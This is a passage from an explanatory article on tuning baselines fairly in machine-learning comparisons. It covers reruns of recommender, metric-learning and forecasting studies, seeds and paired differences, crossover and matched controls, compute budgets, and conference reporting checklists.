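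Papers often report an optimizer's advantage as a speed-up, meaning how many times longer AdamW would have to train to reach the same loss. Because loss falls very slowly late in pretraining, a small tuning gain can change the speed-up a lot. Suppose, as an illustration, that loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.05. An optimizer whose loss is 1.7% lower than AdamW's then has a speed-up of about 1.4. If a better learning rate lowers AdamW's loss by 1%, the speed-up drops to about 1.15, so more than half of the claimed saving in training steps would have come from AdamW's untuned learning rate.

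### Equal trials, equal compute or equal attention

Equal search effort can mean several things:

| Definition | What every model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal trials | the same number of configurations | ignores the cost of a trial |
| Equal compute | the same total training time on the same hardware | favours models that train quickly or have efficient code |
| Equal human attention | the same hours of skilled work on ranges, bugs and results | hard to measure, and depends on experience |

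Which model wins can depend on whether the models get equal numbers of trials or equal compute time. In Dodge and colleagues' sentiment example, training a logistic regression once took about 1.6 seconds on a laptop-class processor, while training a CNN once took 39 seconds on a GPU. With equal trials, the CNN wins after about ten. With equal time, the regression finishes all 50 of its trials in about the time the CNN takes for two. Few users would care about the difference here, because the entire CNN search took about half an hour, but for a model that takes a week to train, search time would decide which model to use.

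Models also differ in how many hyperparameters they have. A grid with three values per hyperparameter has 9 configurations for two hyperparameters and 729 for six, so 20 trials cover the small grid completely and less than 3% of the large one. With random search, the number of hyperparameters doesn't affect the chance that at least one of n trials falls among the best 5% of configurations. That chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% for 20 trials and 92% for 50. But if a model is very sensitive to its settings, even its best 5% may include configurations that perform well below its peak, so it still needs more trials than a model like EASE.

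In *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six forecasting models 20 trials each per dataset, drawn from about 1.5 million combinations of nine hyperparameters. Some trials crashed because they ran out of GPU memory. On the Electricity data, TimeMixer lost 85% of its trials, leaving about three usable scores, while Autoformer lost only 10%, leaving 18. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 18 trials is on average about one standard deviation better than the best of 3. TimeMixer's error of 0.175 on this dataset, against 0.135 for the leading model, Crossformer, may therefore partly reflect its lost trials. High memory use is a real disadvantage for a user with the same GPU, but it is separate from forecasting accuracy.

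Human attention is the hardest kind of search effort to equalize. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang et al., 2020), 31 people tuned the same image classifier on the same data, with the same GPU and at most two hours each. Those with more months of deep-learning experience tended to reach higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.60) and to need fewer attempts. Even among experienced participants, final accuracy differed by as much as 5%. The study covers one network and one small dataset, but it supports the earlier caution about SORA that equal time is only a loose measure of equal effort.

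Most of the experienced participants began by leaving the optional settings at their defaults, and everyone who did so ended above 50% accuracy. Good defaults reflect what earlier users learned. Dodge and colleagues similarly note that a popular model may have a better search space because many people have already narrowed it down, an effort that can't be counted. An old baseline can therefore have an advantage over a new design even when both get the same number of trials. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair. They recommend reporting the expected best score for every search budget, so that readers can compare the models at the budget they have.

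### Best values at the edge of the range

A search with many trials can still be too narrow. This invented example shows a baseline's validation accuracy at different learning rates:

| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 77.9 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 80.2 |

If the team tries only the first three values, it will choose 0.001 and miss 0.9 points of accuracy. Accuracy is still rising at 0.001, the largest value tried, so the best value is probably larger. More trials within the same range would not help, and the expected-best curve would level off near 81.0 even though the search was incomplete.

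If the best value of a hyperparameter is the smallest or largest one tried, the team should extend the range and search again until the best value has worse ones on both sides. Checking the best few configurations is safer than checking only the top one, which may have won by chance.

Xu and colleagues collected the values used in the models' published scripts and usually extended each range by one step in both directions. Several of their best settings were still at the edge of the range tried. On ETTh1, Crossformer and TimeMixer did better with a learning rate of 0.001, the largest of the three tested. On Weather, the best Crossformer run trained for one epoch, the smallest number allowed, which Xu and colleagues took as a sign that Crossformer needed more tuning.

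A search range can't always be extended when the best value is at its edge, because a model trained for zero epochs would learn nothing. But a model that peaks after one epoch may be learning too fast, so one could try smaller learning rates or check the validation score several times within an epoch. Crossformer already had the lowest error of the six models on Weather, so further tuning could only have widened its lead over the others' existing scores. An edge value matters more for a losing baseline, because values outside the range might have changed the ranking.

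## How often results hold when comparisons are rerun

Most of the measurements so far concern one model or one benchmark. Some researchers have instead rerun the published comparisons of a whole field on more equal terms. Their work bears on three separate questions:

- Does the authors' code give the published score?
- Does the proposed model still beat the baselines in a matched comparison?
- Do several models, all rerun under the same rules, finish in the published order?

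A score can reproduce almost exactly while the gain disappears, because repeating an experiment also repeats any unfairness in it.

### A recommender that reproduced and then lost

Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), a neural recommender from 2018, shows the difference between the first two questions. Its developers reported that it beat every baseline on three datasets. They gave the best settings for CMN but did not explain how they tuned the baselines. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) reproduced the CMN results on all three datasets, then added several simple methods and tried 35 configurations of each one with tunable settings.

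The table shows the hit rate, which is the share of users whose one hidden test item appears among their top five recommendations:

| Method | CiteULike-a (saved research articles) | Pinterest (saved images) | Epinions (product ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items, same for everyone | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.543 |
| Nearest neighbours, similar users | 0.821 | 0.689 | 0.351 |
| Nearest neighbours, similar items | 0.812 | 0.697 | 0.382 |
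| Random walk between users and items | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.351 |
| CMN | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.420 |

CMN is not the best method on any dataset. On Epinions it beats the other personalised methods, but a list of popular items, which the original paper did not include, beats all of them, including CMN, by a wide margin.

The original paper did include the nearest-neighbour method based on similar items, but without a setting called shrinkage. For data that record only whether a user chose an item, the similarity of two items is:

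**Similarity = users who chose both ÷ (√(users of item 1 × users of item 2) + h)**

Here h is the shrinkage. If one person chose both of two obscure items and nobody else chose either, the items' similarity is 1 with h = 0 but 1 ÷ 11 = 0.09 with h = 10. For two items with 100 users each, 80 of them shared, the same change in h lowers the similarity only from 0.80 to 0.73. Shrinkage therefore gives less weight to matches that may be coincidences. The rerun tested values of h up to 1,000 and different ways of weighting the data.

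### The neural recommenders of six conferences

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested CMN because its paper was among the relevant ones from four conferences between 2015 and 2018, not because it looked suspicious. They found 18 such papers and could reproduce seven. Simple methods often beat six of those seven.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to 26 papers from six conferences, again published between 2015 and 2018. Twelve had working code and usable data, but for three of those the code did not exactly reproduce the published numbers.

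In the extended study, the team searched 50 configurations for each baseline. The neural models kept the settings that their developers had reported as best, except one, which the team retuned. All models that train in epochs followed one stopping rule, with a validation check every five epochs and a patience of five. This rule replaced some improper choices in the original code, which had picked the number of epochs by test score for at least six of the 12 models. The study fitted about 41,000 models and took 253 days of computing.

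Nearest-neighbour and similar methods beat eight of the 12 neural models. After the team added linear models and matrix factorisation, an older technique that represents each user and item by a short list of numbers, one neural model was still clearly ahead, and only on one dataset. This was Mult-VAE. The size of its lead depends on the baseline and on the score, as results from the first study show for film ratings from Netflix:

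| Method | Recall@50 | NDCG@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk between users and items | 0.356 | 0.325 |
| SLIM, a linear model | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.414 | 0.376 |

Mult-VAE beats the random walk by 16% in both measures. It beats SLIM by 4% in recall and by almost nothing in NDCG.

Tuning does not explain all of the failures. On the data files its developers published, SpectralCF's Recall@20 was 50% above that of the best baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that the published test file contained far more of the popular items than a random split would. On a split made the way the paper describes, SpectralCF scored 0.184, below a list of the most popular items (0.185) and far below the best simple method (0.291). Another model, DELF, did well on a music dataset in which more than half of the test items never occurred in the training data. It tended to put these items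 at the top of its lists, although it could not have learned anything about them.

The neural models sometimes kept their reported ranking relative to each other. The 2017 CVAE paper reported an improvement over CDL, from 2015, and the rerun confirmed it. But both models lost to a simple hybrid method on three of four datasets. A paper that compared its model only with CDL would have reported a real improvement without showing that the task required a neural network.

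Weak baselines of this kind also get reused. Later papers often used Neural Collaborative Filtering, from 2017, as a baseline. On MovieLens film ratings it had a hit rate of 0.549, against 0.559 for SLIM, and on Pinterest it trailed two simple methods on every measure. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that a method improves on the best available ones.

### Metric learning from 2006 to 2019

Metric learning trains a network to turn images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that images of the same class get similar lists. A typical use is searching by image. Papers in this field usually propose a new loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The two classic losses are based on distances between embeddings. The contrastive loss pulls same-class pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss pushes an image to be closer to one of its own class than to one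 of another class, by a set margin.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found papers that reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. They traced much of this to low baseline scores. Some of these scores seemed to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value tends to be around 0.1. Most later papers kept citing the low scores.

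The proposed models had other advantages. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet-50 while its competitors used an older network, GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 finds the right bird species 48.7% of the time on the CUB200 photographs, against 41.1% for GoogleNet. The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's normalisation settings, which the paper does not mention. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on CUB200. Most papers had no validation set and reported the best test score seen during training.

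In the rerun, every loss had the same network, embedding size, image augmentation, batch size and optimizer. Each got 50 search trials, scored by cross-validation on half of the classes, while the other half served as the test set. Musgrave and colleagues then trained each winner ten times. The table shows the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, for six of the 14 methods:

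| Loss | Year | CUB200 (birds) | Cars196 | Online products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3% | 84.5% | 76.1% |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2% | 78.5% | 72.6% |

Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend over the years as a relatively flat line. That is fair for the bird dataset, where none of the 12 newer methods beat the contrastive loss. But the best new loss leads by 3.7 points on the car dataset and 3.1 on the products dataset, well above the uncertainty of about half a point. In relative terms these gains are about 4 or 5%, whereas papers had claimed more than 100%.

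These scores use the combined embeddings of four networks. With one network at a time, ArcFace and SoftTriple beat the contrastive loss on all three datasets, though by less than half a point on the bird dataset.

### Five forecasting models on 14 datasets

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks in their hyperparameter searches. The first version, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), covers five published models and more than 3,500 trained networks, and describes the hyperparameter search and the statistical tests.

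The models were DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer. Each could use a look-back window of 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps, one of four learning rates, one to four layers and one of six layer sizes, which makes 384 combinations. The number of networks trained works out to roughly 40 to 50 per model and dataset. TimeMixer got half as many combinations because its larger versions needed more than 49 gigabytes of GPU memory. The team set the patch length of PatchTST and TimeXer by hand, usually to one day, instead of including it in the search.

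Brigato and colleagues also built their own model, iPatch, by combining ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. They wanted to see whether a modest redesign could appear to be the new best model.

| Model | Average rank over 14 datasets | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|
| iPatch | 3.07 | 0.604 |
| TimeXer | 3.43 | 0.712 |
| PatchTST | 3.50 | 0.738 |
| TimeMixer | 3.57 | 2,408 |
| DLinear | 3.71 | 0.797 |
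| iTransformer | 3.71 | 0.570 |

iPatch has the best average rank, but iTransformer has the lowest average error despite sharing the worst rank. TimeMixer's average error of 2,408 must come from a complete failure on at least one dataset, since it beat DLinear on eight of the 14. One bad result can hide a good record in an average over datasets, and the opposite is also possible.

To test whether the ranks differ by more than chance, the study used the Friedman test. For k models on N datasets, it calculates:

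**Friedman statistic = 12N ÷ (k × (k + 1)) × sum over models of (average rank − middle rank)²**

The squared differences between the average ranks in the table and the middle rank of 3.5 add up to about 0.286. With six models and 14 datasets, this sum is multiplied by 4, which gives a statistic of 1.14. Six equally good models would give about 5 on average, and only a value above about 11 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value is 0.95, so the average ranks are closer together than chance alone would usually put them.

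Brigato and colleagues also compared the models in pairs with a sign test, which counts how many datasets each model wins. Two equal models should win about seven each. The only pair they found to differ was iPatch and iTransformer, with 11 wins to 3 and a reported p-value of 0.05. This is weak evidence, because two equal models would split 11 to 3 or wider, in either direction, 5.7% of the time. Six models form 15 pairs, so if all the models were equal, chance alone would produce almost one such split on average.

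The sign test also misses real differences. A model that truly wins on 70% of datasets would win at least 11 of 14 only a little more than a third of the time. Nobody could name a best model from these 14 datasets, but the models may still differ in quality.

Published rankings changed as well. TimeMixer ranked first throughout its own paper, but in the rerun it performed about as well as iTransformer and PatchTST. Tuning lowered DLinear's error on Weather at a horizon of 96 by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. In an earlier benchmark by another group, tuning had lowered the same error by about 10%. Both tuning searches included the look-back window, which benchmark designers had fixed at 96 steps for every model.

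### Critiques from many fields

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers on how models are evaluated in different areas of machine learning. The same faults recurred across fields, and untuned baselines were among the most common. In graph learning, logistic regression with simple hand-made features did about as well as neural networks and ran orders of magnitude faster. In clinical prediction from patient tables, logistic regression matched deep recurrent networks. In document search, a non-neural method from 2004 outperformed every neural approach developed up to 2019.

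Several of the reviewed papers compared many methods under one procedure, as Musgrave and colleagues did. They covered graph neural networks, image generators and learning from partly labelled data. Apparent gains repeatedly came from unequal tuning budgets and different underlying networks.

The count of 107 critiques cannot give a failure rate, because each critique uses its own standard for whether a result holds up, and people seldom critique a field they have no doubts about.

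This table puts the reruns with a clear count side by side:

| Rerun | Published | Field | Sample | What the rerun matched | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, four conferences | 2019 | Recommenders | 18 papers, 7 reproducible | Data, test procedure; 35 trials for each baseline | 1 of 7 clearly beat the simple methods |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, six conferences | 2021 | Recommenders | 26 papers, 12 reproducible | Data, test procedure, stopping rule; 50 trials for each baseline | 1 of 12 clearly beat all non-neural methods, on one dataset |
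| Musgrave and colleagues | 2020 | Metric learning | 12 newer methods | Network, embedding size, augmentation, batch size, optimizer, 50 trials | 0 of 12 beat the 2006 contrastive loss on all three datasets (2 of 12 with single networks) |
| Brigato and colleagues, first version | 2025 | Forecasting | 5 published models | Search over window, learning rate, layers and layer size | 0 of 10 pairs differed significantly |

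The first two rows overlap, because the seven reproducible papers of the first study are among the 12 of the second.

### What papers disclose about their baselines

A rerun takes months, so readers usually have to judge a comparison by what the paper states. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten checked ten papers published between 2016 and 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Trosten chose the five most cited papers from those years and drew the other five at random from the 200 most cited. None gave a measure of uncertainty or a significance test, while seven had public code. The survey is small, relied on one rater, and did not record whether the baselines had been tuned.

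*Automating ML for Science* (2026) does have a count of tuning. The study gave AI agents the task of improving on 20 published baselines from scientific benchmarks, such as predicting the properties of chemical mixtures. To check how strong those starting points were, it recorded how each source paper had set up its baseline:

| How the source paper set the baseline | Number of papers |
|---|---|
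| Systematic hyperparameter search | 7 |
| Tuned on validation data without such a search | 3 |
| Fixed settings only | 10 |

Half of the baselines had some tuning. The sample is probably better than average, because many of the 20 papers introduce a dataset, and researchers presenting a dataset have less reason to want one model to win.

This share looks much higher than the one in Shehzad and Jannach's review, where two of 21 recommender papers gave full search ranges and chosen values for every model. But the two counts measure different things, because a team may tune its baseline properly without reporting the details. Readers can't tell such a paper from one with an untuned baseline.

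When a paper releases code only for its proposed model, other researchers have to rebuild the baselines before they can rerun the comparison. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined recommenders that try to infer what a user wants at the moment, and found that none of the papers had shared the code for its baselines. It also found that some baselines were not properly tuned, and that some performed below their potential because the experiments limited the size of their user and item embeddings.

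### Whether the counts are too pessimistic

People tend to rerun claims they doubt, and a rerun that confirms everything is probably harder to publish, so published reruns likely overstate how often gains fail. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reduced this bias by taking all the relevant papers from the chosen conferences, but they had to drop 14 of the 26 for lack of working code or data. One of the other 12 held, so the share for all 26 could be anywhere from 4% (1 in 26), if none of the dropped papers would have held, to 58% (15 in 26), if all of them would have. Authors who share code may be more careful than others, which would make the higher figure unlikely, but the study didn't test this.

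Brigato and colleagues selected the top-performing models from a popular benchmark. These models probably perform similarly, so a rerun will find few significant differences between them. Such a rerun is weaker evidence of how the average proposed model compares with the average baseline.

Researchers who rerun comparisons may also undertune the new model. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched 35 or 50 configurations for each baseline but used the original developers' settings for the neural models. This is reasonable if those developers searched well, but less so if the rerun also changed how training ended, because the best settings may then be different. In the metric-learning study, every method used a batch size of 32, which did not suit FastAP and put it last in the main comparison. With batches of 256 on the bird dataset, FastAP improved a lot and caught up with the others, while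 most other results stayed about the same.

The number of trials in a hyperparameter search can also affect how algorithms rank. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied algorithms that learn to choose actions, for example to control a simulated robot. On tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force of a motor, the best score levelled off before the ranking of the algorithms had settled. Someone rerunning a comparison might therefore stop when scores flatten and publish a ranking that more trials would change. The study recommends 25 to 50 trials as a compromise, which is about what the reruns in the table above used. It also found that the choice of hyperparameters affected scores more than the seed did in 92% of the cases examined.

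Changing the random seed can reverse a close ranking. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) describes an earlier test of two programs that find names in text, with published F1 scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When researchers ran both with many seeds, the program with the lower published score did better. Coakley and Gundersen trained image classifiers and forecasting models 100 times per experiment, for 18,600 runs in total. The forecasting models had almost three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers, so a rerun that trains each model only once is more likely to misjudge a forecasting model by chance.

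Some published results hold up. Fregonara and colleagues saw 2 of 40 ranks change when they tuned all the networks the same way. Liao and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet, Netflix film ratings and more than 100 public competitions in which years of reusing the same test set had caused little or no overfitting. They also describe a result that was partly confirmed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. The algorithm PPO had replaced an older one, TRPO. Researchers found that small refinements in PPO's code, such as better initial weights and rescaled rewards, improved results more than the new algorithm did. But PPO still did better than TRPO, both when the two had the refinements and when neither did.

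Tuning does not always close a performance gap. In a second test in *Automating ML for Science*, the agents could only search the existing hyperparameters, with the same computing budget. On some benchmarks, this produced little of the improvement they had achieved by changing the model or the loss.

Reruns rarely repeat the original experiment exactly. The survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that rerun studies often add new models or scores and rely on a limited set of datasets and algorithms. They are therefore better evidence of whether a gain holds under changed conditions than of whether the published number was right.

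### Input length, epochs and stopping on their own

None of the reruns in the table of counts measures how much of the gains came from input length, epoch caps or stopping rules alone. Brigato and colleagues searched the look-back window together with three other settings. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues added baselines, tuned them and replaced the stopping rule in the same study. Musgrave and colleagues matched six things at once. The position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* argues that comparisons in forecasting research overlook important differences in design, so readers can't tell which component improved the result.

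Narrower experiments have tested individual settings, although each covers one benchmark or one kind of task. Nie and colleagues' rerun showed that short input windows had not caused most of FEDformer's defeats by DLinear. Podstawski found that raising the epoch cap consistently reversed one of 36 comparisons in HuggingBench, while correcting facts that had been attached to the wrong items reversed ten of 27.

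The best example of the effect of stopping rules in Liao and colleagues' review concerns image classifiers that must withstand deliberately altered pictures. Researchers had proposed a series of new training methods, but the standard method performed as well as the newer ones when its training was stopped early. In that case, the stopping rule could account for all of the reported progress.

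## Designing and reporting a matched comparison

Researchers who rerun a published comparison have to reconstruct how each model was tuned and trained. The original team can prevent this by documenting those choices, and it should make most of them before training anything.

### Decisions before the first run

The team first decides whether to compare models with a fixed amount of compute or at their best achievable scores, because this choice determines the epoch cap, the search budget and the wording of the conclusion. If the team decides after seeing the results, it can choose whichever comparison favors its own model.

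Next, the team compares the models' configuration files and lists every setting that could differ. For each one, it decides whether to use the same value for all models or choose a value for each. Settings that define the task, such as the data split, the score and the information available at prediction time, should be the same for all models, while settings that belong to a model's design, such as kernel size or learning rate, should be chosen separately. Input length can go in either group, as the dispute over look-back windows shows.

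The list needs to include settings that papers rarely mention. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of two of them. One is whether a forecaster has some weights specific to each series, besides the weights that all series share. The other is whether it receives calendar information about each time step. Moretti and colleagues added and removed each feature in a plain transformer. In a separate experiment they compared five standard sequence layers, the part of a forecaster that combines information from different time steps, and kept the other design choices the same. The table shows differences in mean squared error at a horizon of 96, and a minus sign means a lower error:

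| Dataset | Effect of series-specific weights | Effect of calendar information | Gap between best and worst of five sequence layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −0.015 | −0.019 | 0.018 |
| Weather | −0.024 | −0.008 | 0.001 |
| Traffic | +0.025 | −0.062 | 0.028 |
| Solar (output of power plants) | −0.009 | −0.010 | 0.014 |

On Weather, both hidden choices matter far more than the sequence layer. On Traffic, the calendar information matters twice as much as the layer. On Electricity, the three effects are about the same size, although four of the five layers are within 0.001 of one another. On Solar, the layer matters slightly more than the hidden choices. The columns are only roughly comparable, because the layer experiment used a look-back window of 336 steps on every dataset except Solar, while the other two experiments used 96.

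Papers often leave such choices out. Moretti and colleagues found only by reading TimeMixer's code that its normalisation step contains series-specific weights. Removing these weights raised the model's error on Electricity from 0.151 to 0.180. A team that compiles its list from papers alone would miss a difference of that size.

### Running the search

The team tunes every model over the same candidate input lengths, so that no model is at a disadvantage because it was limited to shorter inputs. Kernel sizes need different treatment because a kernel of 13 covers 13 steps in one network and 13 patches in another. The team can choose each convolutional model's range of kernel sizes so that the receptive field runs from a small share of the input to all of it.

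The epoch cap should be high enough for early stopping to end almost every run. If a run reaches the cap, the team extends it, or repeats it with a longer learning-rate schedule if the schedule depends on the cap. This includes runs that scored close to the winner, since a configuration with a small learning rate may have lost because the cap cut it off. The same applies to the baselines, which a team has less incentive to check.

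The team applies one stopping rule to all models, with the same monitored score, waiting time before stopping and minimum improvement. It also completes the same number of tuning trials for each model and widens any search range whose best value lies at the edge.

The logs then need checking, because the search that ran may differ from the one in the configuration file. Podstawski found that the HuggingBench software ignored the learning rates listed in its search grids and trained every configuration at the default rate. Some trials that were meant to differ were repeats of the same run.

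The team makes every choice by validation score, including the input length and the epoch. It uses the test set only once, after fixing every model's configuration.

### Several seeds and paired differences

The chosen configurations then train again with several seeds that the search did not use, which removes the advantage of a lucky seed.

The same seeds should go to every model, so that the team can subtract the scores seed by seed. In this invented example, each seed also sets the split between training and validation data:

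| Seed (invented figures) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.0 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 81.3 |
| Proposed model | 81.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The uncertainty of the average lead is:

**Standard error of the lead = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of seeds)**

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error is 0.11 and the lead of 0.6 is more than five times as large. If the team treated the ten scores as separate runs, the standard error would be 0.47, and the same lead would look like possible noise. Pairing helps here because a hard split lowers both scores. It helps less if the seed controls only the starting weights and the order of the examples, because two different architectures then have little in common at a given seed.

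Results depend by chance on the test examples as well as the seed, and a team can estimate the effect of the test examples by resampling them. Podstawski resampled test users and notes that the resulting intervals apply only to the particular trained models, because they leave out the variation between training runs. A paper with a small test set needs to estimate the variation from both test examples and training runs.

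The meaning of a paired difference depends on the baseline. In the mood-prediction benchmark EmoPhone, Zhang and colleagues resampled participants to test training methods that help a model handle unfamiliar users. The methods improved the simple underlying network but did not consistently beat the strongest ordinary models. Reporting only the first comparison would have shown a real gain that gives users little reason to switch.

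### The crossover control

Each model now has its own best settings, and the main result compares the models at those settings. A crossover control adds two more configurations, in which each model trains with the settings chosen for the other. The earlier experiment with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S had this form. Continuing the invented news classifiers, where a full search raised the older network to 83.8:

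| Model (invented figures) | Settings chosen for the baseline | Settings chosen for the proposed model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| Proposed model | 83.5 | 84.0 |

The proposed model leads by 0.2 points when each model uses its own settings. It trails by 0.3 when both use the baseline's settings and leads by 0.8 when both use the proposed model's. The team can't claim that the design is better in general, because which model leads depends on the settings. The claim would be much safer if the proposed model had led under both sets of shared settings.

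The control works only for settings that both models have. A transformer doesn't use the kernel sizes of a convolutional network, so a comparison between the two would swap only input length, training length and learning-rate schedule.

### The matched control and the SLIM example

When the proposed model receives something the baseline did not, such as a second training stage or pretrained weights, the team needs a matched control. This is a version of the baseline with the same extra resource but without the new idea.

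One example is *SLIM* (Zhu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a neural network that removes material from lattices while keeping their stiffness. Lattices are repeated cells of thin struts, which engineers use to build light, stiff parts. SLIM processes a lattice in half a second, whereas an optimisation program takes about 42 minutes. Its training includes a new loss term that penalises errors according to their estimated effect on stiffness.

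In the main results table, the success rate rises from 78.37% without the new term to 90.51% with it. A prediction counts as a success if it uses less material than the input and its stiffness error is below 1.25%. The caption calls the two networks "otherwise identical", but the appendix shows that their training also differed. The baseline trained for 1,000 epochs from random weights. SLIM started from the finished baseline and trained for up to 300 more epochs, with a much lower learning rate and smaller batches.

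Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a control that started from the same 1,000-epoch checkpoint and followed the same schedule, with the same seed, but gave the new loss term a weight of zero:

| Network | Training | Success rate | Material removed | Stiffness error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 epochs | 78.37% | 14.54% | 0.831% |
| Control | up to 300 more, without the new term | 82.78% | 15.54% | 0.749% |
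| SLIM | up to 300 more, with the new term | 90.51% | 15.90% | 0.636% |

Extra training accounts for 4.4 of the 12.1 points gained in success rate, or about a third, and the new term accounts for the other 7.7. For the material removed, extra training explains nearly three quarters of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues write in the appendix that the control is the fair test of the new term, but in their conclusion they still credit the term with the whole rise in success rate from 78.37% to 90.51%.

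The comparison is still not fully equal. They tried three weights for the new term on validation data, but the control used SLIM's learning rate, so tuning the control's rate separately might have narrowed the gap. Their significance tests compare the stiffness errors of single networks across 906 test lattices, which shows that the lower error is consistent across lattices but not that it would recur with another seed. The tests showed no improvement in one of the three stiffness components, resistance to shear. The 7.7-point gap is still large, equal to 70 more successful lattices.

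### A worked compute budget

Suppose a team wants to compare five models at four input lengths, with 20 trials per model and length, and to rerun each winner with five seeds:

**Training runs = models × input lengths × trials + models × seeds**

This gives 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 search runs and 5 × 5 = 25 final runs. If every run takes two hours on one GPU, the total is 850 GPU-hours, or about five weeks on a single GPU. A crossover control between the proposed model and the strongest baseline adds ten runs. Rerunning the best configuration at every input length adds 75 more runs, and allows results to be reported at a common length as well as at each model's best length.

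That is the cost for one dataset. Seven datasets would need about 6,000 GPU-hours, or eight months on one GPU. If this is too much, dropping datasets is the best first cut, because each remaining comparison stays as fair as before and the claim simply covers fewer tasks. The team has to choose the datasets before it sees results. The next cuts could go in this order:

| Design for one dataset | Runs | GPU-hours | Claim it supports |
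|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models, 4 lengths, 20 trials | 425 | 850 | How the five models rank when each uses its best length |
| 3 models, 4 lengths, 20 trials | 255 | 510 | How the proposed model compares with two named baselines |
| 3 models, 2 lengths, 20 trials | 135 | 270 | The same, for those two lengths only |
| 3 models, 2 lengths, 10 trials | 75 | 150 | The same, after a short search |

The two baselines to keep are the strongest one in earlier well-tuned comparisons and a very simple one. Halving the trials from 20 to 10 comes late in the order because it lowers each model's expected best score, by about a third of a standard deviation as estimated earlier, and may change the ranking.

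Teams often cut seeds first, but going from five seeds to one removes only 20 of the 425 runs and leaves the team unable to measure how much results vary by chance. Stopping trials that look weak after a few epochs saves more compute, but it disadvantages models that learn slowly, as a short epoch cap does.

Real run times vary more than in this example. In Podstawski's audit, one KGIN configuration took up to 3.9 hours, more than nine times as long as a LightGCN one. One or two slow models may therefore use most of the budget, while a full search for a simple baseline uses very little of it.

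### What to report

Readers can judge the comparison only if the paper reports the same details for the baselines as for the proposed model. The list below gives those details alongside the current requirements of two large venues. NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects submissions without a completed checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* covers papers for the main language-processing conferences.

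| To report for every model | What a reader can check with it | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranges | Whether a best value lies at the edge | partly | partly |
| Number of finished trials | Whether search effort was equal | partly | partly |
| Chosen values, including input length and kernel size | Whether a rerun is possible | yes | yes |
| Best epoch, epoch cap and reason for stopping | Whether the cap cut training short | no | partly |
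| Share of inputs truncated | Whether a model missed part of the data | no | no |
| Which scores come from earlier papers | Whether all models ran under one protocol | partly | no |
| Number of seeds and spread of scores | Whether the lead exceeds chance | yes | yes |
| Total computing, including failed runs | How much searching went on | yes | yes |

"Partly" means that authors have to disclose something related. NeurIPS asks how authors chose their hyperparameters, but not which ranges they searched or how many trials they ran. It also asks for scripts that reproduce the baselines and a statement of which experiments the scripts omit, which may reveal copied scores. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to report their search results, including those below the best score, and to describe model selection, such as early stopping on validation data. Neither venue asks whether the baselines were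 tuned as much as the proposed model.

Other conferences are more specific about the hyperparameter search. The *Reproducibility Checklists* of IJCAI and AAAI, two general artificial-intelligence conferences, cover the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter, the criterion for choosing among them, and the final values for every model. AAAI also asks whether authors used a suitable statistical test. In 2021, ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* asked for the exact number of training runs and the bounds of each hyperparameter. The current ACL Rolling Review questions mention neither.

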